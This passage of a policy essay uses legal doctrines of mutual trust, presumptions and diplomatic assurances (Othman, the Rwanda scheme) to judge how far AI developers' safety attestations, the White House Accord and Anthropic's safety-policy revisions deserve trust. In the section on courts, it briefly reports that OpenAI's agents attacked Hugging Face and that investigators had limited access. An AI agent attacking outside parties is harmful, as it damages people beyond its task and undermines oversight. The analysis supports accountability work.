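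In 2020 a court in Amsterdam asked the Court of Justice whether Poland's courts had become so much worse that it could drop the individual part of the test. It asked again in 2022, after a further decline. The Court of Justice said no both times. In 2020 it explained that dropping the individual part would mean automatically refusing every warrant from Poland, a decision that the legislation leaves to the political leaders of the member states.

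The 2022 ruling did help sceptical courts in one respect. The person resisting surrender must prove his case, but if his evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, the court must ask the other country for more information and may count a failure to cooperate against it. In 2023 the judges also dropped the general part of the test for cases where surrender would seriously endanger a person's health. Until then, Rizcallah writes, the Court of Justice had never approved a complete suspension of trust in a member state.

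### Equivalent protection under the European Convention

The Strasbourg court has its own presumption, which concerns the EU's legal system as a whole. It comes from *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005). Ireland had impounded an aircraft, as an EU regulation on sanctions against Yugoslavia required, and the company that had leased it complained under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention because it was only carrying out a strict obligation of an organisation whose protection of rights was comparable to the Convention's.

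The presumption applies if the state had no room for manoeuvre and the supervisory machinery of EU law was fully used. The Strasbourg court then normally rejects the complaint without examining it further, according to the academic blog Strasbourg Observers (2021). The machinery consists mainly of the Court of Justice, to which national judges can refer questions about EU law. They need not refer a question that raises no serious issue or that the Court of Justice has already answered.

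The second condition requires a capable supervisor to have had a real opportunity to deal with the relevant question. Anthropic's sentence about unnamed external testers of Opus 5.5 would do badly by this standard. The board committees in the White House Accord might do badly too, unless they had reviewed the statement a customer wants to rely on.

A complainant rebuts the presumption by showing that the protection of rights in his case was "manifestly deficient". The standard is demanding, but one applicant met it in the European Court of Human Rights' *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), a case about two men France had surrendered to Romania under arrest warrants. According to the press release quoted in UNHCR's *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France*, both conditions for the presumption held in Moldovan's case, so the judges asked only whether the protection had been manifestly deficient.

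They found that it had been. The French court had solid evidence, particularly from Strasbourg's earlier judgments, that Moldovan faced a real risk of inhuman conditions in a Romanian prison, so it could not simply defer to what the Romanian authorities told it. A case summary by Lexploria, a legal research service, also reports that the judges discounted one supposed safeguard because nobody could use it to assess the risk at a specific prison.

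The presumption didn't apply in Bivolaru's case because France's highest court had decided it without full use of the supervisory mechanism, having declined to refer a serious question about his refugee status to the Court of Justice. The Strasbourg judges therefore examined his complaint in the ordinary way and found no violation. Similarly, a relying party without a presumption has to look at the evidence, which may still favour the party it doubts.

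eucrim's *ECtHR EAW cannot be automatically executed* draws a broader lesson from the judgment: states may not apply mutual recognition automatically and mechanically at the expense of fundamental rights. Not everyone thinks the doctrine does enough for applicants. Pergantis, in *Recalibrating the 'Strict Obligations' Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection*, considers the case law consistent with the logic of *Bosphorus* but unfair to the people who complain.

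### Products built to a harmonised standard

The EU also presumes that certain products, from toys to industrial machinery, comply with the law. Legislation sets general safety requirements, and the European standards bodies write technical documents that describe how to meet them. Such a document becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers.

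*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a manufacturer using a shared method must still comply with the law, but no longer has to defend its own method line by line, because experts have already judged the shared one adequate. Inspectors can also compare evidence from different companies in the same format.

An authority can rebut the presumption by testing the product and showing that it breaks the law. If the standard proves inadequate, the Commission can withdraw its reference to the standard. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can order a product off the market. Some products also need a certificate from an outside body, although these bodies sometimes fail too.

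The EU bases this presumption on the method a company follows. A newcomer that follows the standard gets the same treatment as an established firm, and a careless or dishonest company can't claim the presumption just by being well known. This should appeal to anyone who doubts that AI developers have earned trust as companies.

The AI Act uses the same mechanism for systems it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose models. A frontier developer that followed a harmonised standard for general-purpose models would be presumed to have met the duties the standard covered. Until such a standard exists, the developer may use an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the code doesn't create the same presumption.

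Good standards for AI will be difficult to write. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standards depend on stable methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, but the same model can give different answers to the same question. They recommend that standards define how much a measured property may vary between runs, and that developers decide in advance which model changes will require a new evaluation.

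General standards also can't set one acceptable error rate for every use, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore combine general standards for methods with separate thresholds for each sector. A developer could then fully follow the general standard without showing that its model is safe to use in a hospital.

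The presumption also depends on how clearly the standard is linked to the law. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to legal provisions, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and exposes companies to more litigation. The rewritten Astra claim at the end of the previous section would be easy to match to a legal duty, unlike "our most aligned model".

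### The presumption of regularity for American officials

American courts presume that public officials have properly carried out their duties, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). Whenever someone challenges an official act, the government doesn't have to prove that each official followed the correct procedure or gave honest reasons. The challenger can rebut the presumption with clear evidence.

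Officials work under many outside controls. Statutes limit their powers and often require them to give reasons, inspectors general and Congress can investigate them, and courts can order agencies to hand over records. These records sometimes provide the evidence to rebut the presumption.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. But records from the litigation showed that he had wanted the question from the start of his tenure, and that his own department had solicited the Justice Department's request. The Court concluded that his stated reason was contrived.

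In a more recent case, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, the president had removed collective bargaining rights from workers at many agencies, citing national security. In April 2025, Judge Paul Friedman in Washington found that the union had rebutted the presumption, partly because the White House had complained in a fact sheet about unions' opposition to the president's agenda. An appeals court put his order on hold the following month, so the ruling is weaker authority than the Supreme Court's decision on the census.

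In both cases, the presumption failed because of the government's own words. A developer's internal messages might reveal just as much about the real reasons for a safety claim, but outsiders can rarely compel the company to produce them. Finding no contrary evidence about a developer should therefore reassure a relying party less than finding none about a government agency.

### Criticism of the two-step test

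The EU's test for arrest warrants has attracted the most criticism, because it can require a court to keep trusting a country despite good evidence against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people face surrender to a country where political pressure corrupts one criminal trial in ten, and nobody can predict which. Each person has a 10% chance of an unfair trial. If each must produce specific evidence that the pressure will affect their own case, all 1,000 may fail to stop their surrender, and about 100 of them will then have an unfair trial.

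The individual part of the test works much better when only some defendants are at risk. If the government interferes only in the trials of opposition politicians, a court can refuse to surrender a politician and safely surrender a car thief. The rule that a court must request more information when the evidence is suggestive also helps, although an unreliable country may well answer falsely.

Bonelli and Correia de Carvalho's more basic objection is that the Court of Justice bases mutual trust on the premise that all member states share certain values, but still requires trust when national courts have good reason to doubt that premise. They argue that trust should need continuing justification, and that national courts should have more room for "lawful distrust", which means suspending automatic recognition and looking more closely at the other country.

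Rizcallah would replace the two steps with a single assessment of the risk to the individual. General deficiencies would no longer be a separate requirement, but they would still matter, because a risk is more serious in a country whose institutions are unlikely to correct it. She would also borrow a rule from EU discrimination law to lighten the individual's burden of proof. Once the person had produced initial evidence of a possible risk, the authority that wanted to rely on mutual trust would have to show that the risk didn't exist. In the invented example, evidence that one trial in ten was corrupt might shift the burden for all 1,000 people.

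Defenders of the existing system reply that if every court rechecked every case, cooperation would become so slow that it might stop working. Lord Kerr, who took the claimants' side on the question of systemic deficiency, wrote that an intense examination in every instance would lead to "disarray". Rizcallah herself accepts that completely suspending trust in one country could be extremely harmful, since suspects might flee that country knowing that no other member state would send them back.

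Refusing to trust can also hurt people. In *Romeo Castaño v. Belgium* (2019), the Strasbourg court ruled that Belgium had violated the rights of a murder victim's family by refusing, without a sufficient factual basis, to surrender a suspect to Spain. The Court of Justice makes it harder to refuse an arrest warrant than an asylum transfer, partly because refusing a warrant may let a criminal go free, whereas another state examines the asylum claim when a transfer is refused.

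The workload argument is strong against abolishing the presumption but weaker against Rizcallah's proposal. Courts would still surrender people without a detailed check when there was no evidence of a problem. The extra work would fall mostly on cases from countries with known deficiencies, where checks are most likely to find a problem. Her proposal could still add a lot of work, because nearly everyone facing surrender to such a country could cite the same reports.

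For AI attestations, a single assessment of risk seems preferable because one flawed test method can undermine several of a developer's claims at once, as in the RobotCorp safety case. A customer who learned that the developer's tests regularly missed dangerous abilities would be unwise to keep trusting each new result until someone disproved it. Distrust by a customer also usually does less harm than distrust by a court handling an arrest warrant. The customer can run a test, ask for more evidence or delay a purchase, while the court's distrust could let a suspect escape trial.

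### What a frontier developer has

The presumption for harmonised standards already applies to AI developers through the AI Act. The other three presumptions concern states, the EU's legal system and public officials, so extending them to AI developers is an analogy. None of the rulings described here decided whether anyone should trust a company's statement about its own AI model.

The analogy is still useful because it draws attention to what supports the trust: shared binding rules, independent courts, outside supervision and a party that can be sued. Much of this resembles the legal backing for company accounts, but a presumption depends especially on outside supervisors, who produce much of the evidence that a rebuttal needs. Without these supports, the relying party may simply be presuming that no news is good news. (A state that lacks them may offer a diplomatic assurance, a promise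 about how it will treat a particular person, and courts examine such promises much more closely.)

A frontier developer has some of these supports, but only for some of its statements. If a statute covers a claim in a system card and an outside body with access has checked it, a customer could reasonably give that claim more initial trust than one in the same card with neither advantage.

| Support | EU member state | Manufacturer using a harmonised standard | US official | Frontier developer |
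|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared binding rules | Yes: EU law and the Charter | Yes: product safety law | Yes: the Constitution and statutes | **Partly:** EU and US state laws cover some risks, but many attestations fall outside them |
| Independent courts | Yes: national courts, the Court of Justice and the Strasbourg court | Yes: national courts and the Court of Justice | Yes: federal courts | **Partly:** courts can apply statutes and the general law, but cannot enforce the White House Accord |
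| Outside supervision | Yes: the Commission and international monitors | Yes: market surveillance authorities | Yes: Congress and inspectors general | **Partly:** the Commission supervises general-purpose models in the EU; elsewhere most checks depend on access the developer grants |
| A party that can be sued | Yes: the state | Yes: the manufacturer | Yes: usually the agency or the official | **Yes, with limits:** people can sue the company but not the model, and a false statement may break no law |

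## Judging a promise from a party that has not earned trust

A government usually asks another state for a diplomatic assurance because it has evidence that the person it wants to send there may be harmed. A court would have little reason to presume that such a state will behave well, since its past behaviour is the reason for the request. Courts therefore examine each promise individually. Someone reading a developer's attestation that no law enforces is in much the same position.

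The European Convention on Human Rights and EU law forbid states to send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The ban is absolute, so it protects dangerous people too. A receiving state's assurance that it will not mistreat the person is evidence about the size of the risk. In the leading judgment, *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. The United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that an assurance is never enough by itself and that courts must examine how it would work in practice.

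### Jordan's promise about Abu Qatada

Omar Othman, better known as Abu Qatada, is a Jordanian whom Britain recognised as a refugee in 1994 after he said Jordan had tortured him. Jordan later convicted him twice in his absence over bomb plots. The British government regarded him as a spiritual adviser to terrorists and wanted to deport him. But the Foreign Office had advised since 2001 that the European Convention on Human Rights ruled out deporting terrorist suspects to Jordan. Britain negotiated a memorandum of understanding in which Jordan promised to respect human rights standards. The two countries signed it on 10 August 2005, and Othman received his deportation notice the next day.

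Both sides accepted that without the memorandum he would face a real risk of ill-treatment. The UN Committee Against Torture had called torture in Jordan "widespread and routine", and the main culprit was the General Intelligence Directorate (GID), the security service that would hold him.

The Strasbourg judges first asked whether conditions in Jordan were so bad that no promise could carry any weight. They said this would be true only in rare cases and that Jordan's wasn't one of them. They then listed eleven factors for judging an assurance.

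Two of the factors are whether the court has seen the terms and whether the terms are specific. The judges found the memorandum more detailed and formal than any assurance they had examined before. But they thought it would have been much stronger if it had required Jordan to bring Othman before a civilian judge within a short, fixed time, because detainees are most at risk in their first hours and days.

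A court should also ask who gave the promise, whether that person can bind the state, and whether local authorities will obey. Jordan's king had expressly approved the memorandum. The judges thought it just as important that senior GID officials supported it, since GID staff would have to keep the promise.

Two factors concern the law. The first is whether the promising state is a party to the Convention, and Jordan is not. The second is whether the treatment it promises to avoid is already illegal there. If it is, the promise deserves more scepticism, because the state is offering to obey a rule that its officials already break. This counted against the memorandum, since torture was illegal in Jordan. The memorandum also may not have been binding in Jordanian law.

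The judges also considered Jordan's long and friendly relationship with Britain, which gave it a strong reason not to be seen breaking its word. But Othman said Jordan had tortured him before, and its system for preventing torture was poor, with few prosecutions and no genuinely independent way to complain. He argued that a state which breaks binding treaties against torture can't be trusted to keep a non-binding promise about it. The judges treated the breaches as relevant, but not as an automatic bar to relying on Jordan's promise.

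Britain had funded a Jordanian organisation, the Adaleh Centre, to do the monitoring. The Centre had never monitored a prison, and its head allegedly had relatives in the security services. The judges accepted these weaknesses but were satisfied that the Centre could check on Othman, because its delegation would include medical staff, would see him in private and could alert British diplomats if the GID turned it away.

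The last factor is whether a court in the sending country has examined the promise. A British tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, had done so at length, and both sides could cross-examine the expert witnesses.

The judges gave the factors no numerical weights and didn't require Jordan to do well on all of them. They concluded that the memorandum and the monitoring together removed the real risk that Jordan would ill-treat Othman.

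### Why the deportation was still blocked

Jordan planned to retry Othman, and much of the case against him came from statements by two other defendants, Al-Hamasher and Abu Hawsher. Both said the GID had tortured them. Abu Hawsher said officers had beaten the soles of his feet so badly that the skin came off when he washed. A promise by Jordan not to torture Othman would not undo what it had already done to the witnesses.

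The European Court of Human Rights held that a trial using evidence obtained by torture would be a "flagrant denial of justice". In the 22 years since it first described that test, it had never before found that an expulsion would violate the right to a fair trial. Jordanian law forbade such evidence, but the judges doubted that the rule had any practical value because the court that would try Othman had shown little readiness to apply it.

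They also refused to make Othman prove that the torture had probably happened. A real risk was enough, because torturers work in secret and the Jordanian court had not properly investigated the allegations. A similar rule would be fair to someone who doubts a developer's test results. If the developer holds all the logs and won't share them, requiring conclusive proof means the developer always wins.

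Britain and Jordan later signed a treaty that dealt specifically with evidence obtained by torture, the one risk that the earlier, much broader promise had left in place. Othman returned to Jordan in July 2013, shortly after the treaty came into force, and Jordanian judges acquitted him of both sets of charges in 2014.

### Good faith and the ability to perform

In April 2022, Britain and Rwanda agreed in a memorandum that Britain would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims. Rwanda promised to process the claims properly and to protect people from refoulement, the return of refugees to a country where they face persecution. The memorandum stated that it was not binding in international law and that no court could enforce it. Britain paid £140 million that month and would make further payments to a development fund only if Rwanda complied.

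In *AAA (Syria) and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously held that the government's policy of sending asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful. The first court to hear the case had said it would set aside the government's confidence in Rwanda only if there was compelling evidence against it. The Supreme Court said judges must assess the risk themselves and treat the government's opinion as only part of the evidence. The officials who assessed Rwanda had worked from desk research and two short visits, and had relied heavily on what the Rwandan government told them. A verifier who mostly repeats a developer's own account should get little weight.

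The judges doubted that Rwanda could keep its word, at least in the short term, although nobody disputed its good faith and they accepted that it had financial and reputational reasons to comply. The new arrangement would use Rwanda's existing asylum system with some changes, and that system had decided only 152 cases between 2019 and June 2022. According to the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, it rejected every claim from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis from 2020 to 2022, while Britain granted 74%, 98% and 40% of such claims. Applicants had been able to appeal to Rwanda's High Court since 2018, but none had, so there was no evidence that the appeal process worked.

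A calculation with invented figures shows why good faith was not enough. Suppose a government has a 95% chance of sincerely trying to keep a promise, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance that it keeps the promise is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. Certainty about its sincerity would raise this only to 50%. AI developers have the same problem when they promise to control a model that nobody yet knows how to control.

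The judges gave considerable weight to Rwanda's earlier promise to Israel. From 2013 to 2018, Rwanda had accepted asylum seekers from Israel under an agreement that also prohibited refoulement. UNHCR found that Rwanda had routinely and secretly moved them to Uganda, and gave evidence about more than 100 people. British ministers knew that the arrangement had gone wrong but apparently never investigated why. The government argued that it was irrelevant because it was a separate agreement with another country.

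In *Zabolotnyi*, a 2021 extradition case, the UK Supreme Court rejected the view that a state's broken promise matters only to the country that received it. A state that breaks a promise to one country may break a similar promise to another. Likewise, if an AI company breaks a safety promise to the British government, an American customer should consider that when deciding whether to trust the company's promises.

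Monitoring was also less reassuring than in Othman's case. It might reveal failures and gradually improve the system, but too late for a refugee whom Rwanda had already sent back. People afraid to criticise the Rwandan government might not report problems. The judges accepted that Rwanda could build a better system in time, and ruled only that it had not shown one to be in place.

### A presumption imposed by statute

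In December 2023, the British government responded by securing a stronger promise from Rwanda, which agreed in a binding treaty not to send transferred people anywhere except back to Britain, and to set up a new appeal body. The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024 then required every official and court to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country. Judges could still consider compelling evidence about a person's individual circumstances, but not a claim that Rwanda might send that person on to a dangerous country, which was the risk on which the government had lost in court.

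The Act created the kind of irrebuttable presumption that the EU's Court of Justice had rejected in *N.S.* The government reasonably replied that the Supreme Court had looked at evidence from 2022 and that the treaty had since improved matters. But that was a reason to examine the question again, and the Act barred courts from doing so. The House of Lords tried to make the presumption depend on a monitoring committee confirming that Rwanda had put the treaty's safeguards in place, but the House of Commons rejected this condition.

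Labour abandoned the scheme after winning the July 2024 election. Britain had not forcibly removed anyone to Rwanda under it, although four people had gone voluntarily. Parliament repealed the Act in 2025, so nobody found out whether Rwanda would have kept its improved promises.

A legislature could do something similar for AI by telling courts to treat certain models as safe regardless of the evidence. Developers would face fewer lawsuits, but this would not lower *p*, the probability that a safety claim is false. It might raise *p*, because developers would have less reason to check their claims.

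### The objection to relying on assurances at all

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the legal charity JUSTICE intervened in Othman's case to argue against relying on assurances at all. They pointed out that assurances are unenforceable, so a state can break them without serious consequences. They also thought breaches would rarely be discovered, because torturers know how to avoid leaving marks and prisoners may not speak frankly to monitors for fear of reprisals. This fear is especially reasonable when monitors visit only one prisoner, since the guards will know who complained. The International Committee of the Red Cross refuses to visit single detainees for this reason.

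They also argued that the receiving state has an incentive not to admit a breach, and the sending state has an incentive not to find one, because that would make future deportations harder. Something like this happened after Sweden sent Ahmed Agiza to Egypt, relying on Egyptian assurances. The Swedish authorities felt that asking to see him would suggest a lack of confidence in Egypt, and Egypt tortured him.

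In Othman's case, the European Court of Human Rights said its task was to decide whether a particular promise removed a particular risk. It agreed with a British judge that it would be paradoxical if needing to ask for an assurance meant that nobody could rely on one. The details of an assurance could also make a difference. Monitors would probably stay with Othman for part of his first day in custody, whereas Swedish diplomats had taken five weeks to see a man Sweden had sent to Egypt. The Adaleh Centre was also supposed to visit Othman three times a week early in his detention.

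This is a good answer to the claim that assurances are worthless, but it doesn't fully address the point about incentives. Britain had funded the monitor and wanted the deportation to succeed. The judges thought outside scrutiny would keep the monitor honest, which was plausible for a famous prisoner but would be much less so for an unknown one.

The objection applies fairly well to AI. The White House presented the Accord as an achievement, so neither it nor the companies would gain much by publicising a breach. Employees who see a problem may fear for their jobs, and an auditor may fear losing a client. But some breaches of an AI company's promise are much easier to detect than torture. If a company promises to publish an auditor's report by a certain date, anyone can see whether it has.

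### Twelve questions for a developer's promise

The questions below apply the factors in *Othman* to a developer and add one from the Rwanda case, about whether the developer can keep its promise. The answers concern only the White House Accord's commitment to external assessment.

| Question | The Accord's commitment to external assessment |
|---|---|
| Can the relying party read the full terms? | Yes, although the companies' contracts with their auditors may stay private |
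| Are the terms specific? | Only slightly: there is no required scope, method or frequency |
| Can the person who signed bind the company? | Probably: most signatories are chief executives |
| Will the staff who must carry it out cooperate? | Unknown: the Accord gives auditors no right to see particular systems or records |
| Is the company promising to stop something that is already forbidden? | No, which counts in its favour: hiring an auditor is a new and lawful step |
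| Is the company bound by enforceable rules on the same subject? | Partly: some state laws overlap with the Accord |
| Has it kept similar promises, to anyone? | Mixed, and different for each company |
| Can outsiders verify compliance? | They can check that an auditor exists if the company names one, but not what the auditor found |
| Does the company investigate and correct its own failures? | A board committee is supposed to ensure this, but the public may not see its work |
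| Has the company already harmed this relying party? | Sometimes: Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, has reason to ask for more than other customers |
| Has an independent tribunal tested the promise? | No |
| Is the company able to perform? | It can certainly hire an auditor; whether anyone can audit these models well is less clear |

The commitment does best on the questions about authority and legality and worst on those about specificity and verification, which mattered a great deal in both court cases. Jordan's memorandum would have been much less persuasive if it had said only that an independent person would visit Othman.

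The wording also lets a company set itself a low standard. According to the text in The Western Journal, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". If a company designed a filter to block half of all dangerous requests and the filter did so, the auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. A customer needs to know what the controls are intended to do and whether that is good enough.

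Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint a common auditor for the signatories, so a customer may be unable to compare the companies' results.

### How companies kept earlier promises

The question about past promises is the easiest to answer with data, because the White House obtained similar commitments in 2023. Fifteen AI companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight promises included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy to steal a model.

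*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

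The average score was 53%. OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) scored highest, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the Accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. xAI has no score because it did not sign the 2023 commitments.

Companies did poorly on the measures most relevant to external assessment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and half scored zero, although a company that offers rewards for such reports has good reason to publicize those rewards.

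Security for model weights was worse still. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure is more plausible, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none scored above 67%, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is only loosely related to what they did. Only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either, and most of those companies got full marks anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

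The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but they probably would have done that anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the second group, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

Evidence about later promises is mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three from China, had not done so. Publishing a document is one of the easiest promises to keep and to check, so a 40% failure rate is poor. Stelling and colleagues found the published commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies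 had kept them.

Companies can also change a promise before anyone tests it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. It checked whether a reader of the company's changelog or announcement would have learned of each material change, meaning one that altered what the company had to do, when, or how firmly it was committed.

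The companies properly announced about 36% of material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general type without making clear what had changed or in which direction. They didn't disclose the remaining 30% at all. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By his stricter standard, which counts partial announcements as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

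Companies differed widely in how they disclosed changes to their safety policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2, so readers can find each change, although they must still work out which ones matter. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Several developers also replaced a framework's text without changing the version number, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

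Zhu's figures should be treated with some caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the share of weakenings. A company may have a good reason to weaken a rule, for example because a test has stopped being useful, but that doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the announcement.

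The Accord's signatories warrant different levels of initial trust because their records differ. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can follow through on many voluntary commitments, while xAI has given outsiders much less evidence to judge it by. Even a good record is a reason to trust only what the company promised, which here is to work with an auditor.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did for each part and whether they would have done it anyway. For the Accord, that report would be due on 29 March 2027. A signatory that named its auditor, described what the auditor could examine and published the findings would answer several of the twelve questions.

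## Developers without courts, enforceable duties or legal personhood

A company that signed the White House Accord and then never hired an auditor might face nothing worse than embarrassment. The law can fail to back such a promise in three ways: there may be no court able to find out what happened and rule on it, the developer may be free to rewrite the promise, or there may be no legal person to hold to it. A large American developer is a legal person, but many of its safety attestations have neither a court nor a fixed duty behind them. An anonymous group that publishes a model online may lack all three.

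### No court

If a former employee claims that a developer left several failed tests out of a system card and the developer denies it, no court can demand the test logs and decide who is right. Even an honest developer therefore has no convincing way to show that the claim is false.

Other bodies can do some of what a court does. A board of directors can demand almost any internal record and dismiss the chief executive, so a board committee like the one in the Accord has more power over the company than a private outsider does. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and they have little reason to announce a finding that would drive away customers.

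Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main safety policy, took effect in July 2026. Under it, the Trust receives regular briefings, can require an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval to go ahead when its justification is largely the risks that other companies' models already pose. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, and the formal channel for reporting breaches is open to staff but not customers.

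A customer's contract with a developer can send disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the two sides usually choose together. If the contract makes the developer's safety attestation a term, the arbitrator can order both sides to produce documents and decide whether the attestation was false. Courts in more than 170 countries will normally enforce that decision under a 1958 treaty. But arbitrators have little power over anyone outside the contract, and their decisions are usually confidential, so other customers may never hear of them.

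Outside investigators can publish what they find, but they see only what the company shows them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. Depp writes in *Certified Uncertain* that the investigators spent six days on site and reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts. They had no direct access to the main internal model or to some of the relevant infrastructure, and parts of the record were missing. They relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the large amount of material, and those agents sometimes made mistakes. OpenAI accepted an uncomfortable report, but nobody could have ordered it to fill the gaps in access and records.

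| | Independence from the developer | Power to obtain facts | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Low: directors serve the company | High: can demand internal records | High inside the company, but outsiders can't bring a case |
| Company trust | Moderate: trustees have no financial stake, but the company defines their role in its safety policy | Moderate: Anthropic's Trust gets briefings and can require a review | Limited to certain approvals and appointments |
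| Contractual arbitrator | High, if both sides choose | Moderate: can order the two sides to produce documents | High, but only for those two sides |
| Outside investigator | High, if the developer controls neither pay nor publication | Depends on the developer's permission | None |

A developer could combine the last two. Its contracts could let a customer call in an investigator with access to the test logs, let an arbitrator decide whether the attestation was false, and require both sides to publish the decision. A government or a large bank might be able to negotiate such terms. A small publisher probably couldn't, but it would benefit from reading the decisions.

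### No enforceable duty

Even a powerful court can do little if the developer has broken no duty. A company that writes its own promise can usually avoid breaking it by changing the text first. Anthropic's safety policy is the best-known example.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

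Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

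- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It will then wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

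The company kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also added the Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. It had expected its danger thresholds to be clear, but once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer show that the risk was low and still couldn't show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. Future models might also need some security measures that no single company could provide, and RAND, an American research organisation, had called protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

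Its main argument was that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another reason, which is important for attestations. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. A promise that penalizes honesty this heavily may lead to worse safety assessments.

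Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety pledges worthless. Williams and Freund were also worried at first. Under the old pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, and they doubt that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

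The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From its second version, the policy had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that its pledge was binding. But they are fairly positive about the new policy, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

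That is a good defence of the new text, but it gives relying parties little reason to trust the next promise that would be hard to keep. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused alone while reckless rivals advanced, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause. Anyone who had chosen the company because of the pledge had no vote on the change and no claim to compensation.

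Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next 134 days. Some changes strengthened it, such as the Trust's new power over reviewers. But in July the company clarified its threshold for automated AI research in a way that makes it harder to cross. The threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. But the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so Anthropic was also changing when it would be subject to those checks.

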